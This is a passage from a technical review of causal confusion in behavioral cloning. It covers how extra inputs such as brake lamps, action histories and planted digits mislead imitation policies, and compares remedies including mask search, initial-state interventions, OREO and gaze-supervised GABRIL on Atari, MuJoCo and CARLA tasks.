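Researchers designed the memory tasks so that a policy without history couldn't solve them reliably, and the 2019 experiments included an input chosen to mislead, so neither can show what usually happens. The three tasks that need only a short history are more neutral, because the researchers didn't add a misleading input to them. A long history hurt in two of those three tasks when there was little data, and did little or no harm when there was plenty.

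### Which comparisons researchers report

Published failures are more noticeable than published successes. When adding a camera improves a policy, the camera usually gets one line in the system description, but when it makes the policy worse, the result is surprising enough to be the subject of a paper.

Uneven reporting can make harm from extra inputs look more common than it is. Suppose 100 teams each add an input and measure closed-loop performance with and without it. The policy gets worse in ten cases and stays the same or improves in the other 90. If half of the teams whose policy got worse write about the comparison, and one in thirty of the others do, readers will find five reports of harm and three of no harm. They might conclude that extra inputs usually hurt, even though only one in ten did.

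In the debate about robot memory, Agarwal and colleagues argue that earlier papers criticized plain history so strongly because they hadn't systematically varied the amount of data, the network design and the task. Researchers who propose a new way to handle history also have a reason to include a version without their method that fails. Such failures can be real, but these comparisons are not a random sample.

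Failures can also go unreported, because an engineer who notices that an input makes a robot worse may remove it without mentioning it. Teams that check only held-out loss may not notice the harm, because the harmful input can lower that loss. Torne and colleagues say that reports of harm from past observations have led many researchers to leave them out altogether, so current robot policies may avoid the problem but have no memory. However, some teams may leave out long image histories only because training on them takes a lot of computer memory.

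Common practice doesn't clearly show how often extra observations hurt a policy. Most robot policies use at most a few recent images, which is consistent with the claim that adding past observations can make a policy worse. But most also take the robot's own position as input, which Zhao and colleagues found harmless on familiar tasks and very harmful after the table height changed. Engineers who test a robot only on the table where they trained it would have no reason to remove that input.

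To get a useful estimate, researchers would need to choose a set of ordinary systems before anyone knew the results. For each system, they would remove one input at a time, retrain several copies, and report both held-out loss and closed-loop performance. The grid of policies that Agarwal and colleagues trained comes closest to this, but it covers only one type of policy and one type of input. Even a fairly large survey would give an imprecise estimate. If 5 systems out of 50 showed the full pattern, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 3% and 22%.

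## Ways to stop a policy relying on the wrong input

An engineer can repair a particular policy without knowing how common the failure is. Covering the brake lamp is enough to fix network A, which then receives the same input as network B and has to learn to brake from other cues. Most published remedies are ways to choose which inputs to hide, or to avoid the failure without hiding an input the policy needs.

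### Covering an input, and what that costs

In the earlier example with an imperfect camera and a light, covering the light cuts the policy's error on the road from 50% to 5% but raises its error on the recordings. An engineer choosing by held-out loss would never cover the light, because an extra input never makes the best possible predictor less accurate on the expert's frames. The engineer has to know from another source that the driver ignores the light.

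Taping over the light does no harm because the light gives the policy no useful information once the policy is driving. A speedometer, however, helps the policy decide when to brake. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 16 metres to stop from 50 km/h, but less than 6 metres from 30 km/h. With a pedestrian 18 metres ahead, the faster car has to brake almost at once, while the slower one can wait. A policy that receives a single image and no speed reading can't tell how fast it is going. Covering the speedometer removes one source of the inertia problem, in which a stopped car stays stopped, but the policy then has to guess when to brake.

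Giving the policy two consecutive images would let it estimate speed again, but would also give it a good clue to the last action. De Haan and colleagues accept that a record of the past contains valuable information for driving, even though it also reveals previous actions. In their 2020 paper on copycat agents, Wen, Lin and colleagues tried to separate the two by training the network to discard information about the previous action while still using the history.

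Adding noise to an input is a compromise between covering it and leaving it unchanged. In the example with the camera and the light, the best predictor stops following the light if it is wrong in 4% of frames. An engineer could therefore flip the light in 4% of the recorded frames and get the same driving as if the light were covered. The recorded action is still right after the edit because the driver ignores the light. Changing a speedometer reading from 50 km/h to 20 would produce a false example, because the driver would have acted differently at 20. Cultrera and colleagues add noise to speed readings, but the noise has to be small enough to leave the recorded action roughly correct.

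### Why the recordings can't choose the mask

An engineer can see a brake lamp and cover it, but if the inputs are 30 unlabeled numbers from a network that compresses images, nobody knows which ones to mask. It would be useful to find out from the recordings.

The PC algorithm, one of the best-known statistical procedures for this kind of problem, looks for pairs of variables that become independent once other variables are known. Applied to imitation, it keeps the causal arrow from an input to the action only if the input contains information about the action that the past does not.

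This test fails on MountainCar. Once the past is known, each of the three inputs loses at least 95% of the information it shares with the expert's action, so the PC algorithm would find no input that the expert acts on.

The reason is that MountainCar's physics has no randomness, so the past already determines the car's position and speed. De Haan and colleagues point out that in many realistic tasks the past also determines at least some of the inputs, such as a goal that stays the same throughout a run.

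The test can work for inputs that change unpredictably. On the street in the earlier example, a pedestrian appears or leaves with probability 0.02 per frame. If the recordings showed pedestrians perfectly, the pedestrian would share 0.14 bits of information with the driver's action even given the past, and the light would share none, so the procedure would pick the right input. It fails for inputs that change predictably, such as the car's own speed and position, which the driver does act on.

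### One network for every mask

Since de Haan and colleagues could not identify the causes from the recordings, they tried different masks and measured the results. A mask $G$ is a list of ones and zeros that specifies which inputs the policy may use. With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ masks: 8 for MountainCar, 16,384 for Hopper's 14 inputs, and over a billion for the 30 numbers that describe a Pong screen. Training a separate policy for each mask is impractical, so the method has three steps.

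**Train one network under random masks.** For each training example, the software flips a fair coin for every input and replaces the inputs that come up tails with zero. The network receives the result together with the mask:

$$\pi_G(X) = f([X \odot G,\; G]),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Including $G$ lets the network distinguish a hidden input from one that happens to be zero. The loss is the usual cloning loss. After training, fixing $G$ turns the network into the policy for that mask.

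**Score some of the masks.** If the task has a reward, the engineer fixes a mask, lets the policy run for one episode and records the total. If an expert is available instead, the engineer lets the network act under randomly chosen masks and collects the situations it reaches. The software then picks the situations where the masks disagree most, using

$$D(X) = \mathbb{E}_G\big[D_{KL}(\pi_G(X),\, \pi_{\text{mix}}(X))\big],$$

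which is the average distance between one mask's prediction and the prediction averaged over all masks. The expert says what to do in those situations only, and each mask's score depends on how well its policy predicts the answers. In the car, a pedestrian ahead with the lamp dark would be a good question, since policies that see the lamp and policies that don't would give different answers.

The software can fit a linear model to the scores. The model gives each input a weight $w_i$ and predicts a mask's score as $\langle w, G\rangle + b$, the sum of the weights of the inputs the mask keeps plus a constant. The software draws the next mask at random, keeping input $i$ with probability $\sigma(w_i/\tau)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and $\tau$ controls how random the draw is. It scores the new mask, refits the weights and repeats. At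 the end, it keeps the inputs with positive weights. For Pong, the software estimates 31 numbers instead of more than a billion scores.

The camera and the light make a small test case with four masks:

| Inputs kept | Right on the recordings | Right on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 50% |
| Camera | 95% | 95% |
| Light | 98% | 50% |
| Both | 98% | 50% |

If the linear model counts all four masks equally, an input's weight is the average score of the masks that keep it minus the average score of those that don't. When the masks are scored on the road, the camera's weight is +22.5 points and the light's is −22.5, so the search keeps the camera and drops the light. When they are scored on the recordings, the camera's weight is still +22.5 but the light's is +25.5, so the search keeps both. The same algorithm finds the right mask only when the scores come from something other than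 the expert's own drives.

A linear model can't represent interactions between inputs. Suppose a policy scores 90 with either of two sensors alone, 70 with both and 50 with neither. The linear model gives each sensor a weight of +10, so the search keeps both and the policy scores 70. De Haan and colleagues consider the linear assumption reasonable because the search ends by choosing a single mask anyway, but that mask may not be the best one.

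They also tried a more elaborate first step, which favored masks that fit the demonstrations well and used few inputs. It gave the search a head start on MountainCar but little or no benefit on Hopper, so most of the method's success came from the scoring.

### What the search achieved in 2019 and after

In MountainCar and Hopper, the search with trial runs found the correct mask, which kept the true causes and dropped the previous action. The resulting policy earned close to the reward of a clone that had never received the previous action. The search took tens of episodes, while GAIL needed about 1,500 to do as well in Hopper. De Haan and colleagues didn't run GAIL on MountainCar because standard versions can't handle discrete actions.

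The search recovered part of the lost reward after a small number of expert queries. DAgger did worse with the same number and needed far more to catch up. The comparison favors the search because the experimenters had deliberately added exactly one kind of misleading input, and removing it solved the problem. DAgger makes no assumption about which inputs are misleading.

Trial runs also need a reward, which ordinary cloning does not. The search uses only the total reward for each episode, so an engineer could score a drive by whether the car arrived undamaged. However, policies with bad masks still have to drive the car during these trials.

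For the Atari games, the method first needed a separate network to compress the images, and that compression lowered scores even without the planted digit. Compared with clones that used the same compressed images, the search with trial runs recovered all of the score lost to the digit in Pong and UpNDown, and part of it in Enduro. As a check, de Haan and colleagues compressed a Pong image, replaced the numbers that the search had rejected with random values, and rebuilt the image. The ball and paddles stayed in place, while the digit changed or became unreadable.

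Expert queries didn't work in the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues think agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward there. That is plausible, because in Pong a few moves decide the point and most barely matter, but counting agreements gives them all equal weight. GAIL never did better than chance in these games.

To see how much the search itself contributed, researchers can compare it with a simpler baseline that trains the same network under random masks and then runs it with every input switched on. This amounts to dropout, a standard way to stop a network depending too much on any one input. The baseline helped in MountainCar and Hopper, but less than the search did. Of the three Atari games, it helped only in UpNDown.

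The 2019 method depends heavily on each input describing one thing, so mixing MountainCar's three numbers together lowered its reward, especially when it relied on expert queries. Park and colleagues had a related problem when they rebuilt the method for 27 Atari games. Policies trained on the compressed images predicted the expert's action no better than chance until the researchers also trained the compressing network to predict actions. With the digit on the screen, the rebuilt method averaged 71.7% of human performance without trial runs, compared with 73.2% for plain cloning. In the six games where the researchers added 100 trial runs, scores improved only slightly. These findings suggest that the 2019 results are hard to transfer, but they don't refute them, because the rebuilt version used different experts and single frames.

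*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* also applies this search to robot arms. It applies random masks to the image features of an existing robot policy, then tests the trained policy to choose one mask. The simulated task is to pick up a red cube with one arm and pass it to the other. Six other cubes lay on the table during training, and the researchers removed them for the test. The standard policy's performance dropped drastically, while the version with a chosen mask did much better. It performed about as well as domain randomization, which trains on many varied scenes, without needing the extra demonstrations. The researchers had placed the six cubes deliberately, and the cubes didn't respond to the robot's actions, so the experiment tests a change imposed from outside.

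### Choosing how each demonstration starts

*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for finding the nuisance variables without expert queries or a reward. The method requires control over how each demonstration begins.

Suppose engineers place the car and a pedestrian at random positions, set the car's speed at random, and then let the driver take over. If the driver acts on an input, that input must reflect part of the starting state, and the driver's next few actions must reflect the same part. The method therefore checks whether any state variable is related to both the input's first value and the actions that follow. If none is, it masks the input.

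The speedometer remains an input because its reading and the driver's braking both depend on the starting speed. The lamp is removed, provided that its state in the first frame is independent of where the engineers put the pedestrian. In ordinary recordings the two would be strongly related, since a clip can begin when the driver is already braking, but setting the starting state at random makes them independent.

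Pfrommer and colleagues prove that the method almost never masks an input the expert uses, given unlimited demonstrations and several assumptions, including that the expert's rule stays the same over time. But the method can keep an input the expert ignores. For example, if rain is part of the starting state, the wipers and the driver's speed both respond to it, so the method keeps the wipers as an input. This is usually a safer error than masking an input the expert uses, because the policy's driving doesn't affect the wipers.

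The experiments used two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and steering a two-jointed arm to a target. In the cart task, a colored square in the corner of the image showed the last force on the cart. In the arm task, the position of a red dot showed the last torques on the two joints. The cart policies learned from 1,000 expert runs and the arm policies from 2,000. The network that compressed the images learned from thousands of runs with random actions.

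Averaged over five training runs, the masked policies did far better than plain cloning. On the pole task, they came close to policies trained with the corner of the image covered by hand. A gap remained on the arm task, probably because the compressed numbers still mixed the dot with other information. The researchers had added both indicators themselves, in a way that suited the test. No action comes before the first frame, so they filled in a random one, which made the indicator independent of the starting state.

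### Hiding whole objects at random

*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* proposes OREO, a method that needs only recorded demonstrations, as long as the observations are images. OREO trains the policy to work when any object is missing from the image, without identifying which input is causing the problem.

In OREO, a first network divides each image into a grid and gives every cell one of 512 codes. Cells that show similar things, such as the paddles in Pong, tend to get the same code. While the policy trains, OREO selects each code with probability 1/2 and blanks every cell that has a selected code. Ordinary dropout is easier for the policy to get around because it can blank one part of an object and leave the rest visible. Nothing is hidden when the policy plays, so Pfrommer and colleagues object that OREO weakens but doesn't eliminate the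 policy's attention to a nuisance variable.

The scores from 27 games support that objection:

| | Plain cloning | OREO |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered games | 82.0% | 114.9% |
| Games with the previous action on the screen | 73.2% | 105.6% |
| Points lost because of the digit | 8.8 | 9.3 |

OREO raised the average score by about 32 points both with and without the digit. It beat plain cloning in 25 of the 27 games with the digit and in 22 without it. A few games account for much of the average gain, since the median rose by only about seven points in both versions. OREO is clearly a good way to train these policies, but these scores are no evidence that it made them less vulnerable to the planted digit.

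Park and colleagues interpret the gain in the unaltered games as evidence that those games contain misleading inputs of their own. They give one example, Pong, which displays the score at the top of the screen. They trained one policy on the normal image and another with the score covered. The first played poorly whether or not the score was visible, while the second played well in both cases. Because the scoreboard is part of the original game and covering it during training improved the policy, it is a naturally occurring misleading input. The researchers don't report how well each policy predicted the expert's actions.

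OREO was also tested in the CARLA driving simulator, with 150 demonstrations and no planted input. It raised the success rate from 43% to 70% on routes with one turn, and from 16.9% to 35.7% on longer navigation routes. Ordinary dropout, which hides individual units at random instead of whole objects, reached 59% and 30.4%, so more than half of each gain didn't require hiding whole objects. Each figure is an average over four trained policies.

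### Recording where the driver looks

A human driver's eyes offer another clue to which parts of the picture matter. Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded people's gaze while they played Atari games or drove in CARLA. Their method, GABRIL, turns each gaze point into a bright spot on a dark image, with fainter spots for where the person looked shortly before and after. It then trains the policy on a combined loss,

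$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{BC} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{GP},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{GP}$ is the squared difference between the gaze image and a map of where the network's own activity is strongest. The number $\lambda$ sets how much this counts. The policy doesn't need an eye tracker once training is over. In two games, the method still performed reasonably well when only 20% of the gaze data was available.

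The study ran OREO on the same 15 games. The last column below comes from comparing each method's scores with and without the planted digit:

| Method | Mean gain over cloning, unaltered games | Mean gain over cloning, with the digit | Median loss caused by the digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | | | 26% |
| OREO | 13.0% | 11.3% | 34% |
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% | 18% |

GABRIL's gain doubled when the digit was present, as one would expect if gaze steers the network away from it, while OREO's gain did not double. But in 11 of the 15 games, GABRIL with the digit scored lower than plain cloning without it, so anyone who knew about the digit would usually have done better to erase it.

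For driving, the researchers chose the 10 of 44 benchmark tasks that seemed most likely to cause causal confusion. They planted no misleading cues in the input, and collected 200 demonstrations totaling 71 minutes. GABRIL improved on cloning's driving score by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on unfamiliar ones. They trained only one model per method, so differences of this size could be due to chance. Because they selected tasks likely to cause confusion, the result is also weak evidence about ordinary driving tasks.

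In *Mitigating Causal Confusion in Driving Agents via Gaze Supervision*, Biswas, Pardhi and colleagues (2022) had earlier recorded drivers' gaze in a virtual-reality version of CARLA. They used contrastive training to teach the network to give more weight to what drivers looked at than to the rest of the scene. They called their results preliminary. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues re-tested the approach, it came second to GABRIL in driving but gained only about 1% over behavioral cloning in the Atari games.

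Gaze is an imperfect guide to causes. GABRIL's supporting proof assumes that nuisance variables never affect where the expert looks, but the researchers concede that people get distracted. Drivers also notice some things in their peripheral vision. Most importantly, GABRIL isn't designed to stop a policy from copying its own past actions when it receives a history. Gaze shows which part of an image matters, but in the Grand Theft Auto experiment, the history of recent positions misled the policy.

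### What each method has to know

| Method | Needs besides recordings | Misleading inputs in its tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mask search (de Haan and colleagues) | Inputs that each describe one thing, and either trial runs with a reward or an expert to question | Planted |
| Random starts (Pfrommer and colleagues) | Inputs that each describe one thing, and control of the starting state | Planted |
| OREO | Nothing, but the inputs must be images | Planted; also unaltered games and driving |
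| GABRIL | A human expert and an eye tracker | Planted; also unaltered games and selected driving tasks |
| DAgger | An expert who labels the learner's own situations | Planted, in the 2019 comparison |
| GAIL | Many trial runs | Planted, in the 2019 comparison |

The methods that identify and remove a particular input have been tested only on misleading inputs that researchers added deliberately. OREO and GABRIL improved policies on unaltered tasks, but nobody has shown that a misleading input was making those policies worse, except for the scoreboard in Pong. A method that makes a network use more of the picture could improve a policy for many other reasons.

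### Matching the remedy to the diagnosis

De Haan and colleagues' diagnosis is that the policy has mistaken an effect for a cause, which implies that the input should be removed. This is correct when the expert ignores the input, as with the dashboard lamp or the planted digit. Removing it takes little effort and works without new demonstrations, as long as somebody can identify it.

If the expert does use the input, or nobody can separate it from the others, the better remedy is to gather data in which the input and the real cause disagree. This follows from Spencer and colleagues' diagnosis that there is too little data in the situations that matter. A small amount can be enough. In the camera and light example, when the light is off and the camera reports a pedestrian, the expert brakes in 95 recorded frames and doesn't brake in 245. Suppose a mechanic now switches the light at random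 while the expert drives another 700 frames, or 70 seconds at ten frames per second. The light is off in about 350 of the new frames. In about 166 of these, the camera reports a pedestrian and the expert brakes. In about 9, the report is false and the expert doesn't brake. The totals become 261 frames with braking and 254 without, so the best predictor follows the camera.

For the speedometer, engineers could record many more moments when a stationary car should move off, such as starts at green lights, and give those frames extra weight in training. But the new data has to cover the disagreements that will occur in use, which the extra table heights in Zhao and colleagues' study did not.

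Neither remedy is enough when the policy has to infer a hidden fact from the results of its own actions. Suppose the expert knows before setting off that the road is icy. The learner can find out only by braking and observing how the car responds, so its past actions have to stay among its inputs. A cloned policy will then treat its own gentle braking as evidence that the road is icy. The recommended fix in this case is on-policy training, in which an expert corrects the learner's own drives. If that isn't possible, an engineer with a reliable causal diagram that includes the hidden variables can use it to select inputs, as *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* does.

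A single system can need several of these remedies. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied misleading correlations, hidden causes and covariate shift separately, although real tasks often combine them. If a driving policy can see a brake lamp and a speedometer, and the road ahead is icy, training it would require covering the lamp, recording more starts from a standstill, and doing some drives with an expert in the passenger seat.
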